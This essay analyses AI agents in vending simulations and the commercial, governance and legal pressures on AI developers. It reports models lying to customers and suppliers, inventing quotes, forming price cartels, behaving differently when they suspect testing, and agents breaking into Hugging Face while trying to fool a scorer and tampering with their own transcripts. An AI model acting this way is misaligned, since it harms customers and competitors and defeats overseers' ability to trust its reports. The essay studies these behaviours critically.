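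Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports on the tests the company ran on the model. It quotes instructions that tell the agent its bank balance is all that counts and that it is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits", and calls this wording unusually direct.

Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.20 held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs noticed that it also lied more than earlier models had. In one run, it promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund and did not send it. In its written reasoning, it first predicted that she would probably give up. It then briefly favored paying, because answering more of her emails would use simulated time worth more than the refund. Finally, it decided to skip the payment because "every dollar matters".

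Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, gives more detail from the same test. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been buying from the supplier's competitors. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successes and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

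| Model | Final balance | Treatment of suppliers and customers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about exclusivity and refunds | Recruited rivals into a cartel |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 at maximum effort, $7,971 at high effort | Also deceptive | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 at maximum effort, $5,787 at high effort | No deception found | Less often |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort level | Invented a rival's quote | Proposed it to competitors |
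| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rivals' quotes, paid few refunds | Proposed and joined it |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instance in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, of the deception seen in three other Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported deception again, this time by Anthropic's Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could control his supply.

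Opus 5 followed in July and took first place with an average of $11,181.87, as TechFeed reported. Andon Labs also ran it in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* relays Andon Labs' findings that Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in total refunds across six Arena runs.

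Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. The card has no section on Vending-Bench. The audit and Vending-Bench results could both be correct, since the audit covers many kinds of situation and Vending-Bench covers only one, in which money is the sole measure of success. But a company planning to put Opus 5 in charge of purchasing would learn more from the Vending-Bench results than from the audit's average.

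### Agents that fix prices

When agents are scored on their bank balances, the scores leave out what a price agreement between sellers costs customers. Suppose several vending machines sell cola that costs their owners $1 a can. When the machines compete, the price is $1.50, customers buy 100 cans a day, and the owners make a combined profit of $50. If the owners agree to charge $2.50, customers buy only 60 cans, but profit rises by $40 to $90. Customers pay $60 more for the cans they still buy and lose about another $20 in value from the 40 cans they go without, which leaves them about $80 worse off.

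Opus 4.6 made a similar proposal to its competitors, suggesting $2.50 for soft drinks, crisps and sweets and $3 for water, to avoid "a race to the bottom". Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after joining an agreement, and threatened a price war against agents that undercut it.

The models differ considerably in how readily they collude. In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that this explained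 only part of the difference, because the share of emails in which Fable 5 tried to coordinate was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 and Opus 5 considered or proposed agreements to limit competition even though they knew that price-fixing could be illegal. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that might pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed that competitors divide up products or set minimum prices.

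Other cases are harder to judge. The news site NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 once refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching prices without an agreement is common and generally legal. TechRepublic counts 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT and one by Kimi, a Chinese model. Breaking a truce hurts the competitor who relied on it, but customers gain if the truce was keeping prices up, so the number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm to the public.

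### Whether honesty made Opus 4.8 poorer

At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 earned about $7,900 less than Opus 4.7, which had lied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 links the difference to a change in training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting hostile agents, but left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but it was easier to cheat and worse at bargaining.

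The account suggests a trade-off, but most of the mistakes Andon Labs lists have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and would not lower the price when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

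Opus 4.8 finished with nearly twice as high a balance at high effort as at maximum effort, which narrowed its gap with Opus 4.7 to about $2,200. Andon Labs suspects that the agent lost more information at maximum effort. It must summarise its notes whenever they outgrow the text it can hold at once, and its longer reasoning at maximum effort made it do this more than twice as often.

Some of the gap may still be due to honesty. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars by withholding refunds, by its own estimate, but the gap is thousands. Bargaining matters more, since Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.6 got its 40% discount with a false story about exclusivity. But a buyer can also get a better price by asking another supplier for a real quote. That takes longer than inventing one, so honesty is still a disadvantage, though probably a small one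 for a competent buyer.

Other results also count against a simple trade-off. Fable 5 was more deceptive than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena. GPT-5.5 did better than both without ever joining a cartel. Its success is weaker evidence that honesty is profitable than it seems, because a seller outside a cartel can undercut the members and take their customers.

Most likely, Opus 4.8 was mainly worse at running a shop, and Anthropic removed useful skills along with harmful habits. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability without the dishonesty. Opus 5's results do not show that Anthropic has succeeded, since the model's higher balance came with invented quotes and more price-fixing.

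### How much the instruction explains

One could object that Andon Labs's instructions invited this behavior. An agent told to do what it takes, and judged only on its bank balance, might reasonably infer that ordinary manners don't apply. In the Arena version for Mythos Preview, the instructions also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company. People also bluff when they haggle, and many would do so in a game scored only on money.

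Anthropic takes the objection seriously. It is unsure how much the wording contributed to Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it warns developers to be more careful about telling this model to maximise a single narrow measure than they were with earlier models. The advice is useful, but it depends largely on deployers, who may well write "maximise profit" in good faith because that is their goal.

The most informative experiment would run the same models through the same year with one added instruction, such as "obey the law and keep your promises to customers". The nearest result is from *AM-Bench*, in which agents almost always followed the rules once their instructions stated them. But complying did not cost those agents money, and stated rules might work less well when it does. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and some became less truthful anyway.

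The instruction also cannot explain why models behave differently. GPT-5.5 competed for the same prize as Fable 5 and turned down every cartel. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both ran the standard vending test, but only one lied to customers. These differences must come largely from how the developers built and trained the models, and Anthropic has named the training it thinks was partly responsible in Opus 4.7's case. Training, through its rewards, affects how far a model will go to reach the goal in its instruction.

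Training can also make a model too willing to follow instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This would benefit a deployer that wants a chatbot to tell customers their refund is on its way when it isn't.

### What a simulated year can show

Opus 4.6 ignored a simulated customer, Bonnie, so no real person lost $3.50. Models often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that cheats simulated customers might still treat real ones well.

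The same awareness can make other tests too reassuring. If a model treats people better when it believes its actions have real effects, it may also behave better when it suspects that someone is testing its ethics. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time. Awareness of the simulation therefore makes both the vending results and the good results on audits less certain.

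Andon Labs notes that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, the reasons it gave were usually about punishment. It once declined to raise prices with a competitor because this was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often wrote about integrity. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but if this difference is real, Opus 4.8's good conduct may depend on expecting someone to check.

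Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. A simpler explanation is that "insurance fraud" names a crime, while inventing a quote from a rival supplier sounds like haggling. Researchers could test these explanations by varying how likely an agent is to be caught while keeping the act the same.

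Real shops would provide better evidence, and Andon Labs monitors its own machines for agents that scam customers or send inappropriate emails. But sales of $14,000 across seven machines are small, and those figures date from August 2025, before any of the five models in the table came out. Until someone publishes comparable records for newer models handling real money, the vending results are best read as evidence of what these agents will do under pressure to earn money, not of how often customers will encounter that behavior.

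## Investor pressure, competition between developers and their public commitments

Anthropic left some business training out of Opus 4.8 because that training had contributed to dishonesty in an earlier model, and Opus 4.8 did worse at running a shop. How often a developer can make such a choice depends on its customers, investors and rivals. Developers have tried to protect themselves from commercial pressure by publishing rules for their models, adopting unusual corporate structures and promising to hold back dangerous systems. For most of these commitments, the company itself or people who own shares in it decide whether it has kept them.

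### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Developers need capital mainly for computing power. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in an offering worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

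OpenAI postponed its own public offering and reportedly wanted at least $30 billion from private investors instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

Revenue has grown quickly at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). It also told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, on revenue of $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The table's revenue figure for OpenAI comes from Dina's *OpenAI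 valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026), and the spending figure comes from Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion (reported) |
| Yearly revenue at the latest rate | About $81 billion | Nearly $70 billion |
| Profit or loss | Adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 | Spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion |
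| Ownership | Listed on Nasdaq | Private, under a non-profit foundation |

Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers and landlords $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue, though it has time to grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand before the offering, and the share sales raised about $118 billion more before fees. Together these would cover a little over half of the costs expected by the end of 2030. Because Anthropic spent $34 billion to earn $13 billion, it has to please its next investors sooner than a company that covers its costs would.

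Anthropic's seven largest new investors cannot pressure it through votes, because the shares they bought have no voting rights. But several of these companies make the chips or run the data centres that Anthropic depends on, so it has reason to care what they think.

### From the funding round to the model

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone, but the definition is the part that engineers can measure. Benchmarks such as GDPval and SWE-Lancer follow it closely by testing models on paid work. A system could meet the definition and still be bad at unpaid work such as caring for a sick parent, or at noticing whom its paid work harms. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed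 in their contract to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

The need for money also affects which research gets done. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that amount. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team.

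*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) argues that large technology companies have pushed the field towards bigger, general-purpose models because they have data and computing power that universities lack. It reports that the share of papers at two leading conferences with an author from such a company rose from 13% to 47% over the decade to 2018/19. The share of new AI PhD graduates from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. These figures show where researchers work, but not what they would have studied otherwise. Larger models also turned out to work much better, so researchers with no corporate ties had good reason to study them too.

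Release dates are easier to connect to competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This may be true of the tests it already knew how to run, but a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

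Anthropic's filing for investors describes plans for the kind of research that most worries its own staff. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as having AI do a growing share of the work of building the next AI, and he says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He has long criticized the industry's approach to risk, but a company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to sound like a normal business.

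Anthropic's IPO filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers care about, because securities law requires them to describe risks to people who buy the shares. Still, the most detailed document Anthropic has had to publish about itself mostly omits the risks to everyone else.

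### What normally makes a company spend on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) several reasons why a company might make its products safer. In their account, buyers pay more for safe products and avoid companies with a bad reputation, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. The people who run a company may also not want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues mostly leave this last motive out of their analysis in order to study a bad case. But they find it implausible that companies care only about profit, and warn that treating companies as if they do can make it true.

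They give several reasons why these forces may be weaker for AI:

- Buyers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one.
- Developers and regulators can't measure the risk well either. An overconfident company will test too little, and a regulator may be too strict or too lax.
- Much of the harm is an externality. A biased tool for deciding who gets bail hurts the accused rather than the court that bought it, and nobody can trace a general loss of trust in online information to one company.
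- Good rules take technical knowledge to write, and developers can move to another country.
- A sudden leap in ability might give one company a huge lead before customers, courts or regulators could react.

A company's ability to pay also limits how much a lawsuit can deter it. If an accident could do $5 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its owners can lose at most 30% of the damage.

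### When competition makes developers cut corners

Competition can reduce spending on safety further, but only if coming first is worth more than coming second and moving money or staff out of safety work speeds up development. A company that cuts testing then gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. This incentive is strongest when the leading companies are close together. It disappears if latecomers do just as well, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they often do, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

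The table gives made-up profits for two developers, in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by rushing. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both tested fully. The firms in the layoff model faced the same dilemma over automation.

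Let p be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will test fully. Let a be A's profit if both test, b if only A tests, c if only A rushes and d if both rush. A should test fully if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Cooperation therefore gets easier if the companies trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from shared caution (a higher a), lose less when a rival cheats (a higher b), gain less by cheating (a lower c), or suffer more when everyone rushes (a lower d).

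With the numbers in the table, A will rush however much it trusts B to test fully, because the left side is 1 + 5p and the right side is 3 + 5p. Now suppose customers can tell which model is safer and leave a developer that rushes while its rival tests fully, so that c falls from 8 to 5. A will then test fully if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If long contracts also stop A's customers from leaving for a faster rival, and b rises from 1 to 2.5, the threshold falls to one-third. With the original numbers, a fine of more than 2 for rushing makes full testing the better choice for A, whatever it expects B to do.

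Cooperation on safety is usually easier than it would be in a single round of competition, because developers release models every few months and can build trust and punish a rival that breaks it. Repeated releases help less if one release might decide the race. Companies also can't always see what their rivals are doing, and a company may cut too much from safety without realising it.

Drug companies race each other too, but they don't skip clinical trials, because regulators and courts hold them responsible for unsafe drugs. Industries sometimes do part of this policing themselves. Askell and colleagues note that American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body that people generally regard as more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator backs it.

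The table leaves out effects on the public, as the companies' accounts do. Companies in a price war face the same dilemma, but their customers gain from the lower prices, and an agreement to stop would be a cartel like the ones the vending agents formed. Cooperation between developers benefits the public only if it limits danger rather than competition in general, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which it does.

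### Rules that developers write for their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the spec, a model may not treat earning revenue for OpenAI or selling upgrades to users as a goal in itself. In October 2025 OpenAI added that the model should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance on itself.

Only OpenAI can enforce the Model Spec, and it has not always checked whether its models follow it. The February 2025 version already included a rule against sycophancy. Two months later, an update to GPT-4o broke that rule. No standard test caught the problem, and OpenAI enforced the rule only after users complained.

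The Model Spec also covers what the model does in a conversation, and leaves the company free to choose among models that comply. In the same month that OpenAI added the passage about other people, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. If two versions of ChatGPT both follow every rule, that goal favours the one that brings people back more often.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Amanda Askell led the writing of the January 2026 version. It describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because sales pay for research on the most capable models and give the company more influence over policy and industry norms. But Anthropic does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake, and writes that the company must be willing to give it up when the mission requires. It also wants people to return to Claude only as they would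 to a friend who is good for them.

Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to, and Anthropic enforces it through training. The results have been mixed in vending tests by Andon Labs, which found none of the earlier lying in Opus 4.8 but found Opus 5 inventing rivals' quotes two months later. Outside testers such as Andon Labs have no power to make Anthropic fix the failures they expose.

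Anthropic came under greater pressure over its limits on what customers may do with Claude. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept its position, and now lists the dispute among the risks to its shareholders. Refusing to give in was a real sacrifice, though the rapid growth of the company's other sales made it easier.

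### Who can overrule the managers

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to its shareholders, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

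This allows directors to turn down money, but hardly anyone can force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, that means about 24,000 shares. Such suits are very rare, and someone harmed by Claude has no claim under this duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty might lead some investors to value the shares less. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that the shares sold for $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had planned. Other buyers therefore outweighed any investors who did value the shares less, or investors may have concluded that the duty would cost them little.

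Another safeguard at Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he describes the Trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The Trust is not publicly known to have stopped the managers from doing something profitable.

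OpenAI's history shows that formal control may count for little. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. They may also have thought the board was wrong, since it had explained its decision badly. Whatever their reasons, a board has little power over a company whose main asset is its staff if the staff will leave when it dismisses the chief executive. Anthropic's employees now own shares worth much more than those OpenAI's employees held then.

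In 2025 investors pressed OpenAI to change its structure. The company had capped their returns since 2019, and they wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion round but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the non-profit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected, and OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control in May.

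The deal closed in October 2025. It removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The attorneys general also obtained a condition that directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. On paper this is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance the two, and public officials can enforce it. Investors got most of what they wanted, and the remaining limits were those that people outside the company had the power to require.

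### Promises to stop

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other careful project that came close to building AGI first. Askell and colleagues cite this promise as a way to avoid a harmful race. But nobody outside OpenAI can invoke it, and OpenAI can always decide that a rival is not careful enough or not close enough to AGI.

Safety frameworks are more specific. They list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a developer will have in place before it trains or releases a model with them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under this policy, it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security and filters against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's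 threshold for them. These safeguards cost money and annoyed some users, but they did not delay the product for long.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest safeguards in the second group. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it both leads its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. In return, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

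Kaplan's reasoning fits the payoff table. A company that tests fully while its rival rushes gets 1 instead of 3, and if the rival is just as dangerous, the public gains little from the sacrifice. Replacing a promise the company no longer meant to keep with one it does mean to keep also has some merit. But the old promise was most valuable in the same situation that made it hard to keep. Dropping it also lowers p for other developers, who now have less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back.

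OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already contained a similar exception. It lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI has still held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they can rewrite it.

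### Asking to be slowed down

If developers are in a dilemma like the one in the table, they should want someone to make them all slow down together. In 2026 many of them asked for this. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

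In July, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to investigate, and Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no law required it to reveal so much. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but thought the company was "trying its best". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, recounts the exchange in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

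Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei then proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

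*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for instance by making rules that keep out competitors. Newton takes the warnings seriously but thinks people can reasonably suspect the companies of this, or of marketing.

The charge is more plausible for the assessments and testing than for the waiting period. If assessments and testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Exempting small companies would remove much of this disadvantage. The waiting period does little to protect a leader. If two companies are four months apart and each must wait three months at the same point, they remain four months apart,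 and any foreign rival not covered by the law gains three months on both.

The calls for a shared slowdown are better evidence of companies' incentives than of their sincerity. A company caught in a race would ask for a shared slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible and expected the government to refuse. What a company does without a law is better evidence of its sincerity. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will accept the evaluators by itself but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. The employees' letter is harder to dismiss as insincere, because many of the people who signed it own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

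### Safety as something customers buy

Many people in the industry would reply that commercial incentives also promote safety. Companies that hand work to AI want it to do what they ask, keep their data secure and not make things up, and OpenAI and Anthropic are competing hard for these customers. Research on controlling models can also improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell, came partly from work by safety researchers in 2017. Anthropic argues that it needs to make money because a developer without revenue could not study the most capable models at all.

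This argument is right about many kinds of failure. A developer loses sales when its agent deletes a customer's files or cheats on a coding task, so it has good reason to fix the agent even without a regulator. Competition helps here because disappointed customers can switch to another developer.

It is less clear that buyers reward a model for treating other people well. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though it was still 45% over the three months. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the quality of Anthropic's models and says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Of these three, only Opus 4.8 was honest in the vending tests, so customers don't seem to have been judging the models on their honesty towards suppliers and shoppers.

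Reliability mostly means direct alignment, not social alignment. A company that buys a bargaining agent will pay for one that never overspends, but may not mind if the agent sometimes invents a price quote from a rival supplier. An insurer wants accurate forecasts of how long patients will need care. If the insurer uses those forecasts to cut off payments too early, a more reliable model only helps it do so more consistently.

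## Liability, regulation and taxes as ways to make firms count the harm

Governments can give an insurer reasons to stop using accurate forecasts to cut off care too early, a problem that better forecasts won't fix. A court can make the insurer pay for the harm, a regulator can forbid the practice or order the insurer to study its effects, and a tax authority can charge for the harm in advance. Damages and taxes raise the share of the harm that a company bears (s in the video-site example), while a rule limits what the company may choose, whatever its share.

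### How expected damages enter the calculation

The video site earns 10x − x² by pushing viewers with strength x, which does harm worth 4x to other people. Suppose the victims sue and win with probability p, and the court makes the site pay for the whole harm if they win. The site expects to pay 4px, so it picks x = 5 − 2p. If the victims win one time in ten, x falls only from 5 to 4.8. To bring x down to 3, the best level for society, the court would have to award ten times the harm whenever the victims won.

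This is strict liability, under which the site pays no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a more common rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If a court considers x = 3 reasonable and the victims always sue, the site earns 21 at x = 3 and pays nothing, whereas at x = 5 it would earn 25 and pay 20 in damages. Both rules can lead to the right choice, but under strict liability a court has to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also judge how the company should have designed its product.

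Diffuse harm keeps p low. None of the million coworkers who each lose ten minutes to autoplay will sue. A class action or a state attorney general can combine their claims, but civil courts generally still require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If autoplay causes 30% of the coworkers' bad mornings, every individual claim fails and the site pays nothing. At 60%, every claim can succeed, and the site also pays for the 40% of bad mornings it didn't cause.

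Damages also deter too little when an accident could do more harm than the developer is worth. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion could cause a $5 trillion accident, a precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $5 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to the shareholders, who can lose no more than the company's value. If the precaution costs $2 billion, the shareholders are better off without it.

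### A refund and a break-in

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answers and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

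Making companies honour their chatbots' promises can change how they use chatbots, but the effect depends on how often customers enforce the rule. Suppose a support chatbot makes a false promise worth $500 once in every 1,000 conversations. If the company has to honour every promise, the mistakes cost it an average of 50 cents per conversation, as much as the online shop paid to run its chatbot. A manager who saw that cost might well send refund questions to staff. But if only one misled customer in fifty goes to a tribunal, the expected cost falls to one cent per conversation, which the manager can ignore.

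Moffatt was a customer with a written record of the chatbot's promise, whereas California's suit against OpenAI concerns harm to an outsider, Hugging Face. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer of the security test they were taking. The test's score did not count any damage to Hugging Face.

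The cause is unusually easy to trace in this case because the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. METR also found some of them tampering with their own transcripts, so future cases may be harder to prove. California's allegations are still untested. Even if the state wins, compensation for one break-in would reflect little of the harm a much worse one could cause, so an order to improve safeguards might do more than the compensation.

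### What Meta agreed to change

The largest case so far concerns engagement. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled claims that it had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026). Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, including its separate settlement with Texas. The judge approved the deal with 29 of the states on the day of the settlement (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

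Users under 18 in the participating states are limited to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, and are blocked between midnight and 6 a.m. The Minnesota office calls the limit a "hard cap", but the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes both restrictions as defaults that a parent can lift. Neither restriction applies to direct messages. Meta must also hide like counts, mute most notifications during school hours and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers can turn off autoplay or choose a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will check compliance each year for five years.

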